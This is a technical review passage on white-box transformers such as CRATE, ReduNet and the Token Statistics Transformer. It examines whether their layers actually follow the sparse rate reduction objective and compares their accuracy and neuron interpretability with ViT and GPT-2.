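Yu and colleagues explain that each layer has its own matrices because it receives tokens with a different distribution. The compression term therefore changes from layer to layer. The coordinates change too, because each layer outputs a code for its compressed tokens and the next layer treats that code as its input. As a result, CRATE's intermediate states, unlike ISTA's codes, share no single dictionary that could be used to compare them with the original input.

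For image classification, the training loss measures errors in the predicted labels and doesn't include sparse rate reduction. The two may conflict. Under broad conditions, training a classifier with this loss makes the representations of each class cluster around a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Sparse rate reduction instead rewards tokens that spread out within their subspaces, and Yu and colleagues describe their approach as "at odds with neural collapse". The conflict is not certain, because studies of neural collapse usually represent each image as one vector, whereas CRATE represents it as a set of tokens. Researchers therefore have to measure whether trained layers still compress and sparsify.

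Although the objective helps to explain CRATE's design, the derivation also leaves much of the architecture open. Yu and colleagues say that they made the simplest choice at each stage, and that another component with the same conceptual role would also give a white-box transformer, their name for a transformer derived from an explicit objective.

### Building the layers forward from the data

ReduNet, an earlier network from the same line of research, avoids the problem of parameters losing their meaning in training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes the designer calculating each layer directly from labelled data, without backpropagation. ReduNet's objective is the coding rate of all the examples minus the coding rates of the separate classes.

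The designer passes the training examples through the layers built so far and uses the results, Z, to compute an expansion matrix, E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹. The designer also computes a similar matrix, Cₖ, for each class k, using only that class's examples. The new layer adds a multiple of Ez to each example z, subtracts a multiple of Cₖz, where k is the example's class, and rescales the result to length 1. The designer then repeats this for the next layer.

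E has the largest effect in directions where the examples have small components. It multiplies the first coordinate by 0.12 and the second by 1 when α = 2 and the sums of squares are 8 and 0.5, as before, so adding Ez mostly strengthens the second. Cₖ picks out the part of an example that doesn't fit its class, and subtracting that part pulls the example towards the others in the class.

For training examples, this is an exact gradient step followed by rescaling. A new example has no label, so the layer estimates its class by applying a softmax to the lengths of the vectors Cₖz, giving more weight to classes for which the length is small.

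The textbook demonstrates ReduNet on three clusters of 500 points on a sphere, using 2,000 layers, although a few hundred would have been enough. The clusters became nearly perpendicular, and new points from the same distributions joined the right ones. But the matrices take a lot of computation for large datasets, and the network may need thousands of layers because each improves the objective only slightly. The textbook gives both problems as reasons to learn the matrices by backpropagation, as CRATE does. Every matrix in ReduNet keeps its assigned meaning, but the computation required has prevented ReduNet from competing on large tasks.

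### Attention without comparing pairs of tokens

CRATE's attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. *Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) changes the compression term so that its gradient doesn't require these comparisons.

They use an upper bound on the coding rate. For the matrices involved, the determinant is never larger than the product of the diagonal entries. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has a determinant of 9 and a diagonal product of 25. The two are equal if one first rotates the coordinates so that all the off-diagonal entries are zero. Wu and colleagues therefore replace each log-determinant with a sum of logarithms of diagonal entries, measured in learned coordinates Uₖ. A gradient step on this bound updates token j as follows:

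zⱼ ← zⱼ − (τ/n) Σₖ πⱼₖ Uₖ Dₖ Uₖᵀ zⱼ

Here τ is the step size and πⱼₖ is the estimated probability that token j belongs to group k. Dₖ, which is unrelated to CRATE's dictionary, is a diagonal matrix with entries c/(1 + cm), where c = d/ε² and m is the group's average squared coordinate in the corresponding direction. When m is large, the entry is small, so the step barely changes coordinates in that direction. The step suppresses coordinates in directions where m is small.

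Suppose the tokens (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) form a single group and the directions are the two axes. The averages of the squared coordinates are 4 and 0.25, c is 4, and a step with τ = ½ turns the first token into (1.88, 0.25). The token moves towards the first axis, as in CRATE's exact gradient step. The layer computes only one average per direction, without comparing pairs of tokens, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

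This derivation estimates πⱼₖ with a softmax over groups, which has the same form as the weights in the one-token denoising problem. It does not need the series or a softmax over tokens.

However, the bound equals the original compression term only if the learned coordinates suit the particular input, and the coordinates stay fixed after training while the inputs vary. The gradient also treats the group probabilities as constants, although they depend on the tokens. Wu and colleagues do not force the columns of Uₖ to be perpendicular in practice. They take most of the rest of the network from existing designs, XCiT for images and GPT-2 for text, so the objective accounts for the attention block but not for the whole transformer.

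### Attention alone, derived as denoising

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, leave out the feed-forward block and make a stronger assumption about the tokens, that each consists of a signal in one subspace and weaker noise in all the others. They base this assumption on studies of trained language models in which token representations appeared to lie near a union of low-dimensional subspaces. Each layer adds η times the output of CRATE-style attention to the tokens, with no expansion or sparsity term.

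The signal-to-noise ratio compares the size of a group's component in its own subspace with the size of everything else. Their theorem shows that this ratio grows by exactly the factor 1 + ητ in every layer, where τ is now a threshold applied to the attention weights. With η = 0.5 and τ = 0.6, it grows by 30% per layer, or almost fourteenfold over ten layers.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

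- The subspaces are perpendicular, have the same dimension p and contain equal numbers of tokens.
- The layers already know the subspaces and use the same ones throughout.
- The noise is weak, and the number of tokens N is large.
- The layer sets every softmax weight above τ to τ and every other weight to zero, with τ between ½ and 1/(1 + N exp(−9p/32)).

The proof uses the last assumption to ensure that a token attends to at most one token per head, since softmax weights sum to 1 and at most one can exceed ½. In the head for its own subspace, the token resembles itself far more than any other token, so it attends only to itself and its signal grows by the factor 1 + ητ. In the other heads, no weight passes the threshold, so the noise stays the same.

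The theorem therefore describes a network that has the right subspaces and amplifies each token within its own subspace. It doesn't describe tokens exchanging information, which is the usual purpose of attention. The theorem also requires the subspaces to be fairly large. With 1,000 tokens, τ has no permitted value unless p is at least 25.

The theorem's guarantee is more precise than anything in CRATE's derivation, but it applies to an idealized network. It doesn't cover the models Wang and colleagues trained, because those use an ordinary softmax and learn different subspaces in each layer.

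### Starting from the transformer instead

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022) reverse the procedure. They start from the transformer and look for an energy function, one that its layers would lower step by step. The same idea works in a small example. Take one token z, hold the other tokens x₁, …, xₙ fixed, and define

E(z) = ½‖z‖² − log Σⱼ exp(z·xⱼ)

The gradient is z minus a weighted average of the other tokens, where the weights are a softmax of their dot products with z. A gradient step of size 1 therefore replaces z with that average. A simple attention head computes the same average when the tokens serve as their own queries, keys and values, so the derivation needs no approximation.

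The example is harder to extend to the case where all the tokens move at once, because each token then also appears in the energies of the others, which adds terms to the gradient that ordinary attention doesn't have. The feed-forward block would also have to lower the same energy.

Yu and colleagues argue that objectives found by working backwards are usually very complex and hard to interpret, even though the network may still perform as well. Their own objective is also an energy function with its sign reversed, so the disagreement is about what to give up. Working backwards can keep the architecture close to the original transformer, but the resulting function may not describe anything a person would recognize as a goal. CRATE starts from a goal that can be stated in a sentence, but its eight approximations weaken the link between that goal and the layers.

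## Checking whether the derived transformer follows its objective

Because CRATE's training loss doesn't include sparse rate reduction, only measurements on actual networks can show whether the layers still compress and sparsify tokens.

### The designers' measurements

Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet images through trained CRATE networks of four sizes. At each layer, they computed the compression term, Rᶜ, after the attention block and the share of nonzero token entries after the sparsification block.

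Both quantities fell from layer to layer in most cases, and networks with more layers lowered them more effectively. The main exception was the last layer, where the tokens became less sparse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the linear classifier that follows, which has to combine features. The layers of an untrained network did not lower the two quantities effectively, and training made them much better at it. The learned subspaces of different heads also overlapped little, as the derivation assumes. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the layer-by-layer result, using the sum of absolute values to measure sparsity, and describes the decreases as "predicted by theory".

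These measurements leave out the expansion term, so they don't cover the whole objective. They also don't isolate the effect of the attention block. Between one measurement of Rᶜ and the next, the tokens pass through a sparsification block and another attention block, and the subspaces used to compute Rᶜ change. Any of these three could lower Rᶜ. Testing attention alone requires computing Rᶜ just before and just after the attention block, with the same subspaces.

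### The sign of the attention step

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) made that comparison in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* and found that attention raised Rᶜ. Their explanation starts from the series in the derivation.

For one head, let M = β(UᵀZ)ᵀ(UᵀZ), and let m be one of its eigenvalues. Each m measures how much of the tokens' total size lies along one direction of the head's subspace, and that direction adds ½ log(1 + m) to Rᶜ. For small m,

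½ log(1 + m) ≈ ½m − ¼m²

The first-order term is ½m and the second-order term is −¼m². A gradient step that lowers their sum is

Z − κβ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ + κβ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZMₖ

The middle part comes from the first-order term and shrinks the tokens, while the last part comes from the second-order term and enlarges them. CRATE's attention block keeps only Z and the last part, and replaces M with a softmax. Without the first-order term, the step lowers only the second-order term. Because that term is negative, lowering it makes m larger, which increases the true objective, ½ log(1 + m), when the step should decrease it.

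Rᶜ rose instead of falling in the earlier two-token example because Yu and colleagues left the shrinkage term out of the final architecture.

### A test on random tokens

Hu and colleagues passed 196 random tokens with 384 entries each through 12 attention-only layers. Each layer had six heads with random perpendicular subspaces, and κ and β were both 1. Rᶜ rose at every layer.

They also tried four other updates. With these settings, most of the updates multiply the tokens' size along a direction by a simple function of m, so the results are easy to follow.

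| Update | Multiplier | Effect on Rᶜ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact gradient | m/(1 + m) | falls |
| Both terms of the series | m | rises |
| First-order term only | 0 | falls to zero, by the formula |
| Second-order term only | 1 + m | rises |
| Second-order term with softmax | no simple formula | rises |

Restoring the first-order term is not always enough, because the two-term series shrinks a direction only if m is below 1. If the random tokens have unit variance, m ranges from roughly 36 to 484, so the descent step makes the tokens dozens or hundreds of times larger.

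Unit variance would also explain the last row. A token's similarity to itself within a head would be about 64, while its similarity to most other tokens would be between −16 and 16. The softmax would then put almost all its weight on the token itself, and the layer would double every token. Random tokens don't form groups, so the experiment shows how the step changes the tokens' length but not whether it can draw related tokens together.

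### The whole objective, layer by layer

Hu and colleagues then trained CRATE and three variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. After each of the 12 layers they computed

λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries and λ is 0.1. This is sparse rate reduction with its sign reversed and a count in place of the absolute values, so lower is better.

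Before training, the measure fell almost steadily through the first nine layers and then rose. Training raised it at every layer in all four networks, except in the last few layers of one variant. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information the classifier needs. (Uneven progress is not peculiar to CRATE, as the RoBERTa experiment showed.)

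The early fall is weak evidence about attention, because it also appeared in a variant whose attention step has the opposite sign. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the sparsification block contributes to the compression. Another possible explanation is that the curve mostly shows how many entries the ReLU sets to zero, because the sparsity term can be far larger than R − Rᶜ. With 196 tokens of 384 entries, and half the entries nonzero, the sparsity term is about 3,800, while R − Rᶜ is at most ½ × 384 × ln 6, or 344, if the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the space. This explanation assumes that Hu and colleagues didn't rescale the count, and their formula doesn't indicate that they did.

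Yu and colleagues found that training helps the layers to optimize, while Hu and colleagues found that it makes the measure worse. They can both be right, because Yu and colleagues were describing how effectively the layers reduce the two terms, and Hu and colleagues were describing the level of the combined measure at each layer. If a quantity falls from 100 to 60 in a trained network and from 50 to 45 in an untrained one, it is higher at every layer after training, but it also falls more.

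Training also changes the subspaces that define Rᶜ. If it doubles the length of U's columns, every m quadruples and Rᶜ rises, even for the same tokens. The two studies also used different networks and images. Yu and colleagues used models of several sizes on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues used the smallest configuration on CIFAR.

### How a layer can descend when its attention block does not

Both groups normalize the tokens before each block. In the designers' code, the sparsification block has no skip connection, so its output depends only on the normalized tokens. If attention doubles the length of every token vector, the normalization removes the change.

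The two-token example shows the effect. "Rescaling" means returning each token to its original length, a simplified form of layer normalization. The last step subtracts 0.1 from each entry and sets negative results to zero.

| Stage | Tokens | Rᶜ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) | 1.88 |
| After attention | (4, 0.62) and (4, −0.62) | 2.94 |
| After rescaling | (2.04, 0.32) and (2.04, −0.32) | 1.74 |
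| After sparsification | (1.94, 0.22) and (1.94, 0) | 1.58 |

Attention raises Rᶜ, but the whole layer lowers it. A step along the exact gradient turns the tokens towards the first axis by shrinking them, mostly in their weak directions. The attention step turns them the same way but makes them longer, because it mostly enlarges their strong directions. Rescaling then removes the extra length, which leaves the tokens more compressed than before.

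The designers' curves can therefore fall despite the sign error. But the descent depends on a normalization step that doesn't come from the objective, and nothing guarantees that the step will work for other tokens.

### Variants with a different sign or output matrix

The networks that Hu and colleagues trained differ in how they add the heads' outputs to the tokens. CRATE-C uses the matrices from the derivation, U₁ to U₆ side by side. CRATE-N uses the same matrices but subtracts the result. CRATE-T transposes the combined matrix, which the derivation does not justify. The standard CRATE learns a free matrix W. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues also tried a fixed random matrix and no output matrix (the identity). The table gives test accuracy in percent.

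| Network | Output matrix | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRATE-C | derived | 3.94 million | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| CRATE-Fix | random, fixed | 3.94 million | 80.73 | not reported |
| CRATE-N | derived, subtracted | 3.94 million | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| CRATE-Identity | none | 3.94 million | 83.18 | not reported |
| CRATE-T | derived, transposed | 3.94 million | 85.49 | 60.59 |
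| CRATE | learned | 5.71 million | 86.67 | 62.40 |

Correcting the sign raised accuracy by 4.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.71 on CIFAR-100. But a random matrix helped almost as much on CIFAR-10, and removing the matrix helped more. The derived matrix was the worst of the six choices, so almost any change might have improved on it. This makes it hard to accept Hu and colleagues' interpretation that following the objective more faithfully helps.

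CRATE-N can also lower Rᶜ without following its gradient faithfully. Subtracting the attention output shrinks strong directions most, whereas an exact gradient step shrinks weak ones most. In the two-token example, the subtraction turns the token (2, 0.5) into (0, 0.38). This lowers Rᶜ from 1.88 to 0.18, but it removes the token's component along the axis it was close to and leaves only the component that compression should have reduced.

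The learned matrix W matters on larger images too. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with the derived matrices in CRATE-Base, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.8% to 63.3%. Hu and colleagues write that W "contaminates the framework", and it does limit what either side can claim. Training can bring W close to the derived matrices, close to their negatives, or to something unrelated. The sign argument therefore applies strictly only to networks that keep the derived matrices, and the version people use may or may not have the problem. But the derivation also gives no reason to expect a freely learned W to compress. Comparing a trained W with the U matrices of the same layer would directly test whether a network has the problem.

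### Sparse rate reduction as a predictor of generalization

An objective could be useful even if the layers don't follow it closely, for example if it predicts which networks do well on new data. Hu and colleagues tested this with 64 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the batch size, learning rate, width, dropout and type of CRATE, and stopped each network when its training loss reached 0.01. The generalization gap is the validation loss minus the training loss at that point.

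They averaged their measure over the layers and compared it with the gap using Kendall's coefficient. This is based on whether, in each pair of networks, the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The coefficient is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and near 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated.

| Measure | Width 384 | Width 768 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse rate reduction | 0.445 | 0.407 |
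| Inverse of the classification margin | 0.415 | 0.173 |
| Flatness of the loss around the weights | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| Path norm | −0.191 | −0.415 |

Sparse rate reduction had the highest coefficient at both widths. At width 384, it ordered about 72% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the margin. Its advantage was less consistent when only one setting changed at a time. Among networks that differed only in the type of CRATE, its coefficient was 0.714 at width 384 but 0.375 at width 768, where the coefficient for flatness was 0.573.

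Hu and colleagues describe the coefficient as evidence of a causal relationship, but a correlation can't establish one. They tested causation more directly by adding the measure to the training loss, so that training pushed it down. Penalizing the measure at the last layer raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.74 points for CRATE-C and 0.12 points (12 of the 10,000 test images) for CRATE. Penalizing it at a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered the accuracy of all four networks by 1.2 to 1.9 points. If lowering the measure improved generalization, one would not expect the benefit to depend so much on the layer.

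The result also can't extend directly to ordinary transformers, because Rᶜ needs one matrix per head to define a subspace and an ordinary head has three. Hu and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, along with its small scale.

### The designers' later work

In a footnote relevant to the objection, the 2026 textbook says that the series approximation is meaningful only when the tokens are small, and that layer normalization can enforce this. But standard layer normalization doesn't make them small enough. It gives the entries of each token a variance of 1, so a token with 384 entries has a length of about 20. With 196 such tokens, β = 1 (which the textbook calls the practical choice) and perpendicular subspaces that together fill the space, m averages 196. The series needs m below 1, so training would have to make the normalization's learned scale factors very small.

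The textbook also presents the denoising theorem described earlier, in which the signal-to-noise ratio of the tokens grows by a fixed factor at every layer. The theorem uses a thresholded softmax, but the textbook reports a simulation in which the ratio also rose with the actual attention operator. This supports the idea that attention moves tokens towards their subspaces. It doesn't resolve the objection about Rᶜ, because the layer in the theorem improves the ratio by enlarging the signal while leaving the noise unchanged, which necessarily raises Rᶜ.

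For example, suppose the token (2, 0.5) belongs to the first axis and (0.5, 2) to the second. If a layer enlarges each signal by 30%, the tokens become (2.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.6). The signal-to-noise ratio improves from 4 to 5.2, but Rᶜ rises from 2.39 to 3.00. The expansion term R rises even more, so R − Rᶜ improves from 0.71 to 0.81. Attention can therefore help raise R − Rᶜ even when it fails to lower Rᶜ, the step it was derived to perform. But the theorem's assumptions don't hold for CRATE, which has to learn its subspaces and replaces the derived output matrices.

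The Token Statistics Transformer, which the textbook presents as a more efficient successor, avoids the sign problem because its derivation doesn't need the series.

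## What derived transformers lose in capability and gain in readability

Each attention head in CRATE has one matrix instead of the three in a standard transformer, and the feed-forward block has one square dictionary instead of two wide matrices. These restrictions could make the network less accurate but its parts easier to read. Researchers have measured both effects on photographs and text.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

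*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares CRATE-B/16, which classifies 70.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer that classifies 84.0% correctly. "B" stands for the base size, and 16 is the width in pixels of the patches that become tokens. Smaller patches give more tokens and usually better accuracy, but take more computation.

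The architecture accounts for only part of the 13.2-point gap. The ViT has nearly four times as many parameters, and its designers pre-trained it on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many photographs as the standard ImageNet-1K. The table also includes networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, with results from Wang and colleagues, who built the attention-only transformer, and Wu and colleagues, who built the Token Statistics Transformer.

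| Network | Parameters | Training data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRATE-B/16 | 22.8 million | ImageNet-1K | 70.8% |
| CRATE-L/16 | 77.6 million | ImageNet-1K | 71.3% |
| ViT, trained by Wang and colleagues | 22 million | ImageNet-1K | 72.4% |
| ViT-S, listed by Wu and colleagues | 22.1 million | ImageNet-1K | 79.8% |
| ViT-B, listed by Wu and colleagues | 86.6 million | ImageNet-1K | 81.8% |
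| ViT-B/16 | 86.5 million | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 84.0% |

With about 22 million parameters and the same data, CRATE is 1.6 points behind a ViT trained for 150 passes through the data with augmentation borrowed from CRATE's designers, and 9.0 points behind one trained with a recipe tuned for vision transformers. The table doesn't show how much CRATE would gain from equally careful tuning. But CRATE also benefits less from size, since more than tripling its parameters added only 0.5 points.

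The Token Statistics Transformer loses less accuracy, probably because it replaces only the attention block. It reaches 77.9% with 22.6 million parameters and 80.3% with 68.1 million. The attention-only transformer loses more. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, it scored 71.7% with 22 million parameters, while a CRATE with 39 million scored 79.5%. Wang and colleagues call such results "slightly worse", which understates a gap of 7.8 points.

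### How CRATE-α recovers the accuracy

Yang and colleagues suspected that CRATE's feed-forward block limited its performance, because a standard block has eight times as many weights. Their version, CRATE-α, changes that block in three ways. They measured the effect of each change on base-size networks with 32-pixel patches, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The weight counts follow from the sizes of the matrices.

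| Feed-forward block | Weights in these blocks | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CRATE | 7.1 million | 68.5% |
| With a dictionary four times as wide | 28.3 million | 73.8% |
| With a separate output dictionary | 56.6 million | 75.8% |
| With a skip connection | 56.6 million | 76.5% |

The wider dictionary accounts for 5.3 of the 8 points. The new block starts with a code of zeros, takes two ISTA steps, and multiplies the resulting code by the dictionary. This is closer to ordinary sparse coding than the original block, which used each token as the first guess at its own code. However, sparse rate reduction rewards sparse tokens, and the new block outputs a reconstruction of the token, which need not be sparse. The original reason for dropping the expansion term also no longer applies, because a dictionary with more columns than rows maps some nonzero codes to zero and so can change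 the coding rate a lot.

The second change gives the block a separate output dictionary, so sparse coding no longer determines how the block turns the code into an output. Suppose a token is (2, 0.5), the original dictionary is the identity matrix and the threshold is 0.1. The code is then (1.9, 0.4). Multiplying it by the same dictionary gives (1.9, 0.4), a slightly shrunken copy of the token, but multiplying it by an output dictionary with the two columns swapped gives (0.4, 1.9). The code describes the token correctly in both cases.

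The skip connection then adds this output to the original token. With a single dictionary, the result in the example would be (3.9, 0.9), almost twice the token, which serves no purpose in the derivation. With a separate output dictionary D̂, training can learn any useful update. If the block took only one ISTA step, it would compute

z + D̂ ReLU( ηDᵀz − ηλ )

This is a standard feed-forward block with the same offset for every hidden unit. The main remaining structural difference is the second ISTA step, which adds competition between overlapping columns.

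Yang and colleagues write that the new architecture "still preserves the mathematical interpretability of the model". That is partly true of the hidden code, which can still be read as an approximate sparse description of the token, but not of the whole block, whose output is no longer an optimization step on sparse rate reduction. Accuracy recovered as the block regained the size and most of the form of the one it had replaced. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since enlarging the original CRATE had hardly helped.

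After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the base-size CRATE-α reaches 81.2% with 16-pixel patches and 83.2% with 8-pixel patches. The large version, with about 254 million parameters, reaches 85.1% with 8-pixel patches. The 8-pixel scores aren't directly comparable with ViT-B/16's 84.0%, because 8-pixel patches produce four times as many tokens as 16-pixel patches. With 16-pixel patches, the base version scores 2.8 points lower than ViT-B/16 and needs 47% more arithmetic for an image of the same size.

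The best-matched comparison uses the large networks with 16-pixel patches. CRATE-α scored 84.6% on images 336 pixels wide, and the ViT scored 85.2% in a similar set-up. The two processed images at almost identical speeds. Yang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that CRATE-α catches up as it grows, but they gave the large CRATE-α bigger images than the base one, which may account for some of the improvement.

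### Objects in the attention maps

The best evidence that CRATE is more readable comes from its attention maps. A vision transformer has an extra token, the class token, that collects information for the final classification. Its attention to the image patches gives a map of which parts of the image it draws on. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) found that in CRATE these maps often outline the main object, although training used only class labels.

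To measure this, they turned the maps from the second-to-last layer into masks and compared these with hand-drawn outlines. The score is the area the two share as a percentage of the total area they cover, so 100 is a perfect match. They used the best-scoring attention head for each network. All the networks in the table use 8-pixel patches.

| Network | Training | Small | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
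| CRATE | class labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| ViT | class labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| ViT | DINO, without labels | 27.0 | 27.3 |

CRATE outlines objects better than a ViT with the same kind of training, but its lead falls from 9.8 points to 4.4 at the larger model size. An ordinary ViT outperforms CRATE when trained with DINO, a method that trains networks to give consistent outputs for different views of an image. A derived architecture is therefore one way to get object outlines, but not the only or most effective way.

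Yu and colleagues then swapped the two blocks separately in the small networks, which shows where the effect comes from.

| Attention block | Feed-forward block | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRATE | CRATE | 23.9 |
| CRATE | standard | 22.0 |
| standard | CRATE | 18.4 |
| standard | standard | 14.1 |

Putting CRATE's attention into a ViT raises the score by 7.9 points, and putting in its feed-forward block raises it by 4.3. Since the training is the same in every row, the outlines must come from the architecture, mostly from the use of one matrix per head. These results aren't evidence that compression produces the outlines, because CRATE's attention step has the wrong sign for lowering the compression term. A simpler explanation is that a head with one matrix compares tokens by similarity, so patches of the same object tend to attend to one another.

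In a stricter test, a procedure called MaskCut used the networks' token representations to find and outline objects in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the base-size CRATE scored 1.0 for its outlines, the ViT 0.4 and the DINO-trained ViT 1.8. Yang and colleagues report 1.1 for the base version of CRATE-α and 1.4 for the large one, so the changes to the feed-forward block did not remove the property. All these scores are far too low for practical segmentation.

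Individual heads also seem to specialize. Yu and colleagues picked four heads by looking at their attention maps for an image of a horse, then found that the same heads marked the legs, body, face and ears of other animals. However, they chose these heads by hand and did not count how many others had no recognizable meaning.

The Token Statistics Transformer gives a different kind of map, because each layer estimates which group every token belongs to. Wu and colleagues found that patches from the foreground of an image tended to fall into the same group. They also found that the network's compression term, measured on 500 training and 500 validation images, fell in most layers. However, like CRATE, the network uses a freely learned output matrix in place of the derived one, so the derivation alone doesn't guarantee this decrease.

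### Loss on text

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, built a CRATE that predicts the next token and compared it with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They widened the dictionary to the width of GPT-2's feed-forward block but used the same dictionary for input and output. At the 12-layer base size, CRATE has 81.2 million parameters and GPT-2 has 123.6 million.

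The loss is the average negative log probability a model assigned to the token that came next. Bai and Ma give exact loss values for the smallest models.

| Layers | CRATE | GPT-2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.06 | 3.83 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.23 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 3.11 | 0.35 |

A difference of 0.35 means that GPT-2 typically gives the correct token about 1.4 times as much probability. The small models have almost the same total number of parameters, but most of these store the vocabulary, and a CRATE layer has only about half as many parameters as a GPT-2 layer. Bai and Ma plot the base models' losses and describe them as close, but acknowledge that GPT-2 does better. CRATE's loss was still falling after 160 billion tokens of training, when GPT-2's had nearly levelled off.

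Yang and colleagues report losses for larger models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-2 had 2.85, an earlier CRATE with 60 million parameters had 3.37, and a CRATE-α with 120 million had 3.14. The last figure may overstate CRATE-α's disadvantage, because they stopped its training at 55% of the planned steps.

The two other derived transformers were also trained on OpenWebText. The table gives their losses on two text datasets that were not in their training data.

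| Model | Parameters | WikiText | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Attention-only, one matrix per head | 102 million | 4.65 | 4.70 |
| Attention-only, one matrix per head | 182 million | 4.22 | 4.47 |
| Attention-only, ordinary heads | 122 million | 4.19 | 4.42 |
| Token Statistics Transformer | 110 million | 4.77 | 4.98 |
| Token Statistics Transformer | 304 million | 4.30 | 4.45 |
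| Token Statistics Transformer | 655 million | 3.99 | 4.32 |

The Token Statistics Transformer needs about five times as many parameters to match GPT-2 on LAMBADA. Wu and colleagues reused GPT-2's training settings without tuning them, so better settings might narrow the gap. In return, the base-size model uses far less time and memory on long texts, taking 46% of the time and 24% of the memory at 8,000 tokens.

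The attention-only models suggest that the loss in capability comes at least partly from using one matrix per head, as the derived versions do. With ordinary heads, the network nearly matches GPT-2 even without feed-forward blocks. With one matrix per head, it falls behind even when it has many more parameters. The gap is larger in predicting the last word of LAMBADA passages, where GPT-2 gets 40% right, the version with ordinary heads 38%, and the two derived versions 25% and 29%. Wang and colleagues suggest that real token representations are more complex than their model assumes, and that ordinary attention may handle them better.

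Bai and Ma instead explain CRATE's higher loss by suggesting that forcing activations to be sparse makes prediction harder. Two findings make this less likely. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used a simple penalty to make more than 99% of feed-forward activations zero, with a negligible effect on downstream tasks. Bai and Ma also found that CRATE's activations are less sparse than GPT-2's. The shared matrices seem a more likely cause, although no experiment has isolated their effect in CRATE's language model.

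### Explaining individual neurons

Bai and Ma wanted to know whether CRATE's neurons are easier to explain. In CRATE, a neuron is one entry of the sparse code, and in GPT-2 it is one hidden unit of the feed-forward block. They scored each neuron with an automated method from OpenAI:

1. A language model reads excerpts of text, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what activates it.
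2. A second language model sees only this explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, multiplied by 100.

For example, suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 4. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 10 would score 100, because the score depends only on the pattern. Predictions of 0, 4, 4 and 0 would score 0.

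The three versions of the score differ in the text used for the predictions. "Top and random" mixes excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones, and "random only" uses only random ones. Anthropic's version uses eight-token excerpts that cover the whole range of activations. Each cell gives CRATE's average score first, then GPT-2's.

| Layers | Top and random | Random only | Anthropic |
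| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

Bai and Ma report that CRATE improves on GPT-2 by up to 103%, a figure that comes from the random-only score at six layers. The relative improvement is even larger at two and three layers, where GPT-2's score is close to zero. But GPT-2 does better on all three versions of the score at one layer, and the two models are nearly level on two of them at twelve layers. In models with three or more layers, CRATE's scores vary less from layer to layer than GPT-2's on all three versions, but at two layers this is true only of the Anthropic version.

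All the averages are very low. CRATE's top-and-random average at twelve layers is 0.068, and a correlation of that size would account for less than half a percent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Some neurons score much higher, such as one in the three-layer CRATE that scored 44 with an explanation about messenger RNA and cancer cells. But for a typical neuron in either model, the explanation hardly helps to predict when the neuron will be active.

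The results also depend on the second language model, which makes the predictions. Bai and Ma used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for the main results, then repeated some tests with a version ten times as large. With the larger model, CRATE's top-and-random lead over GPT-2 shrank from 3.4 points to about 0.2 at two layers and from 4.6 to 1.6 at three layers, but hardly changed at six. Part of the apparent difference between CRATE and GPT-2 was therefore due to the smaller Llama model's weaker predictions.

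The random-only version may also favour CRATE because its activations are denser. A neuron that rarely activates will often be inactive throughout five random excerpts, which leaves little for an explanation to predict. Bai and Ma explain the low scores of very sparse features on long excerpts in a similar way, but they don't apply this reasoning to the comparison with GPT-2.

The paper also tests two other explanations for CRATE's higher interpretability scores. A half-trained CRATE scored lower than the fully trained one, so a worse model is not automatically easier to explain. The 12-layer CRATE also scored higher than a 6-layer GPT-2 with the same number of parameters.

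### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

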